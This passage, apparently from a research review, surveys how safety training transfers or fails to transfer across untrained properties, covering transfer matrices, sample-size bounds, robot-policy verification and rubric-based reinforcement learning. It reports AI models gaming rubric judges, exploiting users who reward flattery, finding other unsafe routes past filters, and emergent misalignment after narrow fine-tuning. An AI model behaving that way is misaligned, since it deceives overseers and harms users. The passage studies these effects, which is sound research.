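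Software can find some of the overlap between test and training prompts. *TAP* (2026) compares them by the words and word pairs they share. All 100 JailbreakBench prompts closely matched a training prompt because the researchers had included that benchmark in the training data, so they stopped counting it as held out. In StrongREJECT, 26 of 313 prompts were close matches. Comparing words this way finds copies but misses requests for the same harm that are worded differently.

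Category labels can show which kinds of harm were rare in training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a language model assigned every training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories. After standard preference training, models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in the rare categories (each under 5% of the training data) and to 16.5% in the others. The rare categories may simply be harder, so this gap doesn't measure transfer. A single label also doesn't show when a prompt belongs to two categories.

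Holding out a benchmark is easier than holding out a property, but it is a weaker test. Two benchmarks may both cover weapons, so success on the held-out one may only show transfer to new prompts. Even so, this test can change how methods compare. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognise unsafe content. Probes with carefully optimised boundaries did better on the seven benchmarks used in training, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained on six and tested on the seventh.

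In reinforcement learning, developers can filter out too much. If they remove every task that involves customer data, the agent cannot learn that a supplier will trade a discount for that data, so no compensatory failure can develop. Developers should keep those tasks in training and switch off the check for leaks.

Earlier stages of training may also have covered a property, and filtering the latest training data can't undo that. Testers can reduce this risk by inventing properties that earlier developers are very unlikely to have trained on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) uses eight arbitrary rules about formatting and style, which a program checks by matching text. However, breaking such rules harms nobody, so models may treat them differently from real safety properties.

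### Why two baselines can disagree

The matched control isolates the effect of the safety signal. The starting model shows whether the whole training process left the system safer than before. These comparisons can point in opposite directions:

| Leak rate (invented) | Starting model | Matched control | Safety-trained model | Against starting model | Against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20% | 45% | 30% | 10 points worse | 15 points better |
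| Case 2 | 40% | 15% | 25% | 15 points better | 10 points worse |

In case 1, learning the task made leaks more common, and the safety signal reversed part of that increase. Safety therefore transferred, even though the final model leaks more than the original. In case 2, the final model is safer than the original, but it would have been safer still without the safety signal.

Ordinary training can cause this kind of damage even when its data look harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to give harmless answers to prompts it would originally have refused can make it comply with harmful requests too.

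Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, compared all three kinds of model and found that the effect of safety training on useful work depended on the baseline. The agents completed computing jobs with a limited allowance of outside requests. When Shen authorised a larger allowance, the starting model scored 0.834 for verified work, the model trained only on the task scored 0.999, and the model trained with a penalty for violations scored 0.965. The safety-trained agent was therefore more useful than the starting model but slightly less useful than the one trained only on the task.

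### The transfer matrix

Training on one property at a time shows which properties affect which. Let vⱼ again stand for the violation rate of property j. The transfer matrix T has the entries

Tᵢⱼ = vⱼ(model trained on property i) − vⱼ(matched control)

Each row is a training run, and each column is a property that evaluators measure. The diagonal entries show whether each run worked on the property it targeted. Each off-diagonal entry is the Δⱼ defined earlier.

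The figures below are invented. They follow from the covariance rule for an agent in which overspending and leaks mostly occur together, overspending and incomplete reports mostly occur separately, and leaks and incomplete reports occur independently. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Overspending | Data leaks | Incomplete reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Violation rate of the control* | *50%* | *30%* | *20%* |
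| Trained on overspending | −41 | −16 | +10 |
| Trained on data leaks | −12 | −26 | 0 |
| Trained on incomplete reports | +7 | 0 | −18 |

Training on overspending reduces leaks by 16 points (transfer) and increases incomplete reports by 10 points (compensatory failure). The two untrained entries in the first row average −3, so reporting only the average would suggest a slight general improvement and hide the failure. Training on leaks leaves incomplete reports unchanged.

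Averages hide failures in real evaluations too. According to *aiXamine* (2026), the language model Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others.

A real matrix can also show whether the effects are symmetric, as the covariance rule predicts for small, equal penalties. If two mirrored entries had opposite signs, that would suggest the influence of something the rule leaves out, such as parameters shared between prompts. Orgad and colleagues published a matrix of this shape for harm categories, but its entries show the effect of deleting parameters, not of training.

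The matrix needs n training runs for n properties, plus the control. Leave-one-out also needs n runs, but each run trains on all the properties except one, which is closer to what a developer would release. The results can differ because penalties interact. The three-route example shows this if late delivery counts as a third property. The agent takes route B when only overspending is penalized and stays on route A when only leaks are. Both routes deliver on time, so both matrix entries for late delivery are zero. When both violations carry large enough penalties, the agent takes route C, which is late every time, and only leave-one-out would reveal this failure.

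Finding all the interactions between safety properties would require testing every combination. With ten properties, that takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 training runs, one for each non-empty subset. A smaller experiment could include ten runs that each train on one property, ten that each leave one out, and 45 that each train on a pair, for a total of 65 runs plus a control.

### How many attempts and how many properties

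A clean record doesn't mean a violation rate of zero. If the true rate is v and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives a 95% upper bound:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Shen's safety-trained agent broke no rules in 48 attempts at software repair and validation tasks. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is therefore about 6%. Lowering that bound below 1% would take 299 attempts without a violation, and lowering it below 0.1% would take about 3,000. In some of Shen's comparisons, the 48 attempts cover only 24 tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts.

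Measuring a change takes more attempts. In the purchasing agent's first table, incomplete reports rose from 8% to 15%. With 48 attempts per model, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −6 to +20 points, which is compatible with transfer, no change or a large compensatory failure. About 320 attempts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. To claim no change, researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

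Testing many properties produces false alarms. A ten-property matrix has 90 off-diagonal entries. Even if training affected none of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag four or five on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05 / 90, or about 0.0006. The stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss, and missing a compensatory failure may be worse than a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to use the first matrix as a screen, then repeat the flagged entries with fresh tasks and new training runs. Training results vary by chance from run to run, and retesting the same model cannot reveal that variation.

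*Utility-WAM* (2026) similarly warns that, in robot tests, a negative estimate from a limited number of runs doesn't prove that a component harms performance on a task. It compares success on 50 tasks with and without a component that predicts the future. The component appeared to lower success on 21 tasks, but by at most 2.5 points on 19 of them.

The strength of the evidence for a claim about untrained properties in general depends on how many properties researchers hold out. If they hold out a random sample of ten and safety transfers to all ten, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of untrained properties to which safety does not transfer. With two held-out properties, the bound is 78%, and testing each with a thousand more prompts would not lower it. These bounds are optimistic because researchers usually test properties that somebody has already thought of, which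 are hardly a random sample.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that any finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule. An agent that has protected customer data in every test might have learned to protect personal data, or only to avoid sending long lists of names. The paper recommends extending the test cases systematically. For this agent, that could mean trying a single name, then a photograph, then a voice recording.

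### Judges, logs and useful work

A policy learns whatever its judge rewards, including behavior the judge rewards by mistake, so the judge used in training is likely to overrate the trained policy. Evaluators should use a different judge and withhold the training rubric from it, because the rubric would focus the judge on the listed criteria.

Some properties can be tested without a judge. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation". A program then checks the agent's execution log against these rules. This can catch violations that aren't visible in the final answer. In one experiment, language models had to locate functions and classes in software projects, and one rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in something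 the agent had actually looked up. With the default instructions, the model Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its attempts, but none of those correct answers passed the check.

Under this rule, an answer that contains no names, paths or numbers passes automatically, so refusing to answer counts as compliance. When Elkoussy and Perez tried stricter instructions to answer only from evidence or refuse, most of the improvement in the larger models came from refusals.

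They also compared the rule with a judge model that had access to the log. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of attempts, slightly more than the roughly 75% expected by chance from two unrelated checks with those pass rates.

Log checks can only use what the log contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the log's contents matter as much as what the formal language can express. If a log lists the agent's emails without their contents, no rule can detect a leaked customer list. Logs should also cover the whole attempt. In one of Shen's simulated workflows, an agent can publish with an outdated test report and renew the report afterwards. The violation then appears in the history but not in the final state.

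Evaluators need a separate check for blanket refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* tested for it with 200 harmless instructions. The fine-tuned model refused 3.5% of them and the original model refused 3.0%, so the change in the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests did not come from a general change in willingness to answer.

Evaluators should also measure useful work. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) recommend the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the property. They describe an experiment with agents that handle customer transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the filter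 blocked actions while the agents worked rather than training them, but the result closely resembles the switch from route A to route B. A low safe success rate can result from refusals, mistakes or violations, so evaluators should also report how often each occurs.

Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

### Exhaustive checks in robot navigation

Testing examines only a sample of situations, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a chosen region, at least for small neural networks. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) applies formal verification to mapless navigation, in which a robot must reach a target using only laser distance readings and the target's relative position.

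In their work, a property consists of a region of inputs and an action that the robot must not choose there. In a simplified version with five lasers, x₀ to x₄ are distance readings from one side to the other, x₅ and x₆ give the target's position, and y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the network's scores for moving forward and for two alternatives. The robot takes the action with the highest score. "Do not drive forward into an obstacle" then becomes:

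if x₀, x₄ ∈ [0.95, 1], x₁, x₃ ∈ [0.03, 0.08], x₂ ∈ [0, 0.05] and x₅, x₆ ∈ [−1, 1], then y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂

When something is directly in front and the sides are clear, the property requires forward motion to score below both alternatives, wherever the target is.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, explain how to count violations exhaustively. A verifier checks whether a region of inputs contains any violation. If it doesn't, the whole region is safe. If it does, the verifier checks whether the region contains any safe input. If there is none, the whole region is unsafe. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the procedure on each part, then adds up the unsafe parts. In a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of 10,201 possible input pairs (87.7%) broke the property. This percentage weights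 all possible inputs equally, although a robot may never encounter most of them, so it doesn't measure how often a robot's attempts would break the property. Exact counting also becomes impractical as networks grow, because the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

The navigation study checked four policies against five hand-written properties, each forbidding one movement when an obstacle was in the way. It also ran the policies in an environment not used in training.

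| Safety signal in training | Sum of the five violation percentages, after training with fixed obstacles | Average collision cost in the new environment | Average successes in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written properties | 1.89 | 84.9 | 8.2 |
| Penalty for collisions | 2.58 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Limit on collisions | 2.22 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Properties generated from collisions | 1.74 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

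The policy trained on hand-written properties came second in the exhaustive check, but in the new environment its collision cost was about 35 times that of the policy with a simple collision penalty. A collision did not end an attempt, so a robot stuck against an obstacle could accumulate a large cost. The new environment also changed both the surroundings and the kinds of danger, so the experiment cannot show whether the failure came from missing properties or from poor transfer to a new place. The low violation percentages did not predict the failure.

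They could not have done so, because the proof covers only the regions and actions in the list. When the researchers introduced moving obstacles, they had to write extra properties for the back of the robot. Without those, the verifier would return the same percentages however the robot reacted to something approaching from behind. The method in the table's last row reduces this problem by turning each collision in training into a new property. But it learns only from collisions that happen, so it would never produce a property about blocking a fire exit, for example.

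Verification can also become part of training. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the size of the unsafe region by sampling and penalise the policy in proportion. The policy is then trained on the verified properties, so a test of transfer would have to use properties left out of the penalty.

### Verification work since 2025

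Newer methods locate violations as well as detect them. Two policies can both fail a yes-or-no check even if one has a single small unsafe region and the other has many, as *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) points out. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to policies with memory and to teams of agents, and maps where a policy tends to fail in a grid world. Comparing such maps for a safety-trained policy and its control could show where violations have moved.

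Approximating a network's unsafe inputs can be much faster than mapping them exactly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

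He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, checked a condition that their training constraints did not include. They trained robots with various limits on coming too close to obstacles, then calculated the range of actions each policy could take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They counted a state as safe if all nine actions sampled from that range avoided a collision. This tests avoidance of the same hazard under new conditions rather than a new property, but the comparison is set up the right way because the constrained policies and an unconstrained one shared the same basic algorithm and network design.

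The unconstrained policy was verified safe in 98.4% of states. Four of the five constrained policies scored lower, at 94.1% to 97.4%, and the fifth, trained with the researchers' own method, scored 99.1%. But the unconstrained policy collided in 15% of attempts, compared with 4% for the constrained policy that scored 97.4%. The smaller differences are comparable to the variation between training runs, and each policy was tested only on states it had reached itself. Still, ranking policies by verified safety can give a different order from ranking them by collisions, so evaluators need both measures.

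*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) proposes tracing properties to parts of a network by disabling one neuron and verifying the policy again to see which properties fail. If one neuron supported two properties, that would help explain why training on one affects the other.

None of these methods yet scales to large language models. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain operations that break the assumptions of many verifiers, and that checking long sequences of actions quickly requires too much computation. Researchers therefore verify an agent's plans and logs, which requires a formal version of each property. Dantas and colleagues identify writing these formal versions as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English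 into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A faulty translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property, and a verifier cannot check for a harm that nobody has described.

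## What gets worse when only the listed criteria are rewarded?

Researchers can look for damage outside a rubric by having judge models grade a trained model's answers twice, with and without the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On most of their medical questions, judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't.

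### Listed criteria that the judge gets wrong

In this kind of training, each question has its own rubric. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 otherwise. The reward is:

R = (Σ wₖ gₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / Σ |wₖ|

Suppose a rubric on a child's fever gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for listing common causes and −2 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that explains urgent care, omits the causes and gives no wrong dose scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, where the 2 is credit for avoiding the wrong dose. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, every weight was positive, so an error lowered the score only if some criterion gave credit for avoiding it.

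The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

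To see how much of the apparent progress was real, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion was not counted as exploited if even one panel member accepted it.

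The judges' most common mistake, about a third of 53,447 cases, was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion with several parts. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

The policy trained with the weak judge also eventually got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

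### Worse answers under a better judge

A more accurate judge solves much of this problem, but it can only apply the criteria it has. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

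| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The pattern was the same for all three judges. Overall quality fell in all four runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

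The rating for factual correctness needs careful interpretation because it depends on the number of errors, not their frequency. The judges were instructed to give a 7 to an answer with no detectable errors, a 5 to one with one or two, and a 1 to one with five or more. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and an answer almost three times as long would get a lower rating even if each claim were as reliable as before. The judges were also not neutral about length, because they were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

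### Misjudged, outweighed and missing criteria

A quality is fully untrained only if no criterion mentions it, but listed qualities can also decline. If the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, the training signal is wrong. If the judge is right but the criterion carries little weight, the policy can sacrifice that quality to score higher on other criteria.

The decline in factual correctness belongs partly to the second case. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, taken from 500 prompts, by what they check:

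| What the criterion checks | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, names or topics are included | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers are included | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Something unwanted is left out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Claims are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Some rubrics listed correctness, and the policy met those criteria slightly more often after training. Rubrics also listed criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, and the policy met those less often. Because these criteria were listed, the decline isn't evidence about unlisted properties. The clearest gain was in adding safety disclaimers, but the panel rated the policy's advice slightly less safe than before.

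Conciseness can also decline even when the rubric rewards it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on rubrics for ordinary chat. The total score rose throughout training, while the conciseness score fell steadily. Conciseness criteria made up only a third of the weight for communication style, which was a small part of the total. The policy earned more reward by adding redundant points that happened to satisfy other criteria.

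When Xia and colleagues gave each group of criteria equal influence, conciseness held up better and the total score rose just as fast. Late in training, the model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard averaged 72.5, compared with 67.4 under the ordinary sum and 69.5 under the better version of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out criteria at random. In medicine, where the groups were already more balanced, equal influence added only about 2 points on HealthBench, which supports the idea that heavily weighted criteria had crowded out the others. But changing the weights cannot help a quality that the rubric omits, and each prompt's rubric covered only two to five of the groups.

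### Does rewarding inclusion explain the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Developers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The policy can therefore gain points by writing more.

The researchers describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational. Answers that met more of a prompt's inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the criteria met (−0.01). These correlations compare eight checkpoints from a single run. Length and rubric score both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated across checkpoints, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing many answers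 from the same checkpoint would remove this problem and provide the covariance used in the covariance rule.

They also repeated their analysis on HealthBench, where criteria against unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's ratings fell less there, with conciseness down 1.38 points and overall quality down 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubric. But that balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them.

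*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because its experiments changed the reward itself and repeated each training run three times. Two measures were central. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each example, and appropriateness is the score on criteria that clinicians agreed on and that training did not use. One of the appropriateness criteria, for instance, is that an answer states an emergency referral clearly and doesn't bury it in other text. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B:

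| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Each criterion scored separately, points summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with critical criteria weighted more heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that count only if the answer meets all of them | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

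Training on the sum of the points cut appropriateness by more than half, and shorter answers barely helped. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria or scoring the list as a whole, without changing the wording, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Summing therefore causes part of the loss, because it lets the policy make up for a missed decision with easier points.

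Small edits to the untrained model's answers show this incentive. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could score higher after both edits. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward.

However, every reward-trained version in the table remained far below the untrained model's 54.1, so most of the loss has another cause. The policy could still earn points by adding material to different groups. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the model from learning much. By contrast, appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers used imitation learning, fine-tuning the model on a fixed set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Rubric scores can evidently be used to select good answers, even though repeated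 optimisation against the rubric produced bad ones.

The results also differed by subject. When points were summed, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Adding correct but unrequested material earned almost as much under the writing rubrics (18.9 points) as under the medical ones (22.7), so rewarding inclusion doesn't always make answers worse. The paper doesn't settle why writing improved, but suggests that a model may work new material into a story or essay, whereas it would simply append it to medical advice.

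### Earlier evidence from general preference data

Researchers found similar side effects before rubrics became common. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 human choices between answers, based on general helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers (the supervised stage) and then went through preference training, with or without a separate reward model.

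| Property | Test | Average relative change | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | Both |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with stereotyped statements | 150% worse | Supervised |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer | 25% worse | Supervised |
| Privacy | Revealing details marked as private | 12% worse | Preference |
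| Toxicity | Continuing provocative sentences | No clear change | Neither |

Two of the three harms arose mainly from imitation, before any reward was involved. Imitation and preference training had opposite effects on toxicity. About 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, so imitating them made the models slightly more toxic. But 8.6% of the rejected answers were highly toxic, so learning to favor the preferred answers brought toxicity back down.

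The stereotype result may reflect agreeableness more than prejudice. The test presents a statement, such as a slur about an ethnic group, and asks whether the model agrees. The share of "Yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user says.

The same tendency to say "Yes" could also explain the one improvement. The ethics test describes an action and asks whether it is morally wrong. All 983 actions were wrong, so "Yes" was always correct. The share of "No" answers fell from 56.8% to about 39%. A model that had only learned to say "Yes" more often would look more prejudiced on one test and more ethical on the other. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the model's judgement had improved, since a model with better judgement would answer "No" to those.

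Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but later evidence is mixed and doesn't cover very large ones. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that preference training left covert racial bias, the kind that shows only in indirect tests, largely unchanged across training methods, datasets and base models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary instruction-following models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with counterparts trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models trained with rewards gave stereotyped answers to 14.4% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models, and their average toxicity score was 31.4%, compared with 17.7%.

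Other properties improved, including resistance to leaking private data. After seeing examples that encouraged disclosure, models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model revealed private data in 49.7% of attempts, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary versions. Kini and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge run at 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. However, that result concerns misjudged criteria, and they didn't report ratings of unlisted qualities at those sizes.

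### One kind of reward in three settings

The setting can also affect what happens to an unrewarded property. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. In Therapy Talk, the chatbot acts as a therapist for people with harmful habits. In Action Advice, a general assistant answers people considering starting such a habit. In Political QA, the model discusses politics. A judge model simulated the user and supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be.

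Half of the users in each setting were "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement or agreement even when it was bad for them. The other half preferred cautious or balanced answers. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how harmful each answer was. The main measure was the peak harm gap during training, which is how much more harmful answers to gameable users were than answers to the others when the difference was largest. The researchers also rated 150 answers themselves, and GPT-4.1-mini's ranking agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another.

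| | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's role | Therapist | General assistant | General assistant |
| Sign that a user is gameable | Notes on the user's character | Writing style | Writing style |
| Correlation of harm gap with model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Correlation of harm gap with general capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Share of reward variation that harm explains | 5% | 29% | 65% |

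Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two settings. The political result is the least reliable, because leaving out a single model could reduce its correlation with size to 0.12.

To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three cumulative steps until it resembled Therapy Talk. Giving the chatbot the role of a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. Adding notes that described some users as easily influenced moved the correlation slightly further, but results varied a lot between runs. The result came close to that of Therapy Talk only when they also gave both groups the same writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval. Because each step built on the last, the experiment doesn't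 show what matching the writing style would do alone.

The last row of the table suggests that it also matters how much reward safe answers can earn. In Therapy Talk, the harmfulness of an answer explained little of the variation in reward, and answers that asked the user a question tended to score well. Safe answers could therefore score about as well as harmful ones, just as route C earns almost as much as route B in the purchasing example. In Political QA, agreement with the user explained most of the variation, so there were far fewer safe ways to please a gameable user. The researchers caution that these percentages reflect only the answers the models happened to produce, not every possible answer.

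Safety tests before training were of little use in predicting harm afterward. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a harm gap of zero, but the 4-billion model later had a larger gap than even the two smallest models in its family. Of seven safety benchmarks, a test of sycophancy was the best predictor. Safer scores on it had a correlation of −0.87 with the harm gap in Action Advice, but in Therapy Talk the correlation was weak and positive.

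The change of direction was in the correlation with size, although the paper's title attributes it to safety training. The researchers tested the effect of earlier safety training more directly by running Therapy Talk with two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not yet learned to act as chatbots. Both developed large harm gaps, while their chat versions showed little or no exploitation. This suggests that earlier training protected the chat models, but that training also taught them to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a therapist. The paper reports no such comparison for the other settings, so it provides no evidence that safety training made exploitation worse.

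### Compensatory failure or side effect?

Showing compensatory failure requires a matched control. Li and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier stages. This shows only that the whole process had a side effect, because longer training on any conversations might also have changed how often the models said "Yes". Their privacy result is somewhat more specific, since most of the increase came after the supervised stage, but it also lacks a matched control. Training may also have covered privacy and prejudice, since the data were meant to teach harmlessness in general.

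Kini and colleagues' comparison can't show compensatory failure, because the reasoning rewards contained no safety signal to isolate. Their baselines also aren't matched controls. DeepScaleR-1.5B, for example, had learned from a stronger model's answers before its reward training, so its behaviour reflects both kinds of training. Eshuijs and colleagues also rewarded user satisfaction, not safety. The harm they found is a side effect of that reward, and their one direct test of earlier safety training suggests that such training is protective.

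Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained policy only with the untrained model, and did each run once. Their only controlled comparison is between the weak and strong judges, which were used with the same prompts, rubrics and settings. It indicates that misjudging the listed criteria made overall quality worse, but it does not show that rewarding those criteria correctly harmed the unlisted ones.

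*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to showing compensatory failure. Its policies shared the same prompts and criteria, and summing the points left appropriateness 9 to 11 points lower than grouping the criteria or scoring them together. But all of these policies trained on the full list, so the comparison shows the effect of how the criteria were combined, not of whether any criterion was included. The clinicians' criteria may also overlap with the training rubrics, which could have included the same emergency referral in other words. In that case, the policy neglected a property it was trained on because other points outweighed it.

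A direct test would train two policies that differ only in whether one group of safety criteria is rewarded. The group could be the criteria for disclaimers, which showed the largest gain in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The test would then score how dangerous each policy's advice is, ignoring disclaimers. If the policy rewarded for disclaimers gave more dangerous advice, the reward would have made the advice itself less safe.

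## Does training on one kind of harm make a model safer on others?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the first experiment on it. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that nobody had asked for also began to give malicious advice and act deceptively. This did not happen in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

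Researchers have since looked for the converse, emergent alignment, in which training on one kind of safe behaviour makes a model safer in other ways. The covariance rule cannot explain this because it treats each prompt separately. If training on requests about harassment also makes a model safer on requests about nerve agents, for example, the effect must come from parameters that affect the answers to both.

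### Safety training on a single category

Del Pinal and colleagues first made a helpful-only model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow ordinary instructions. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection.

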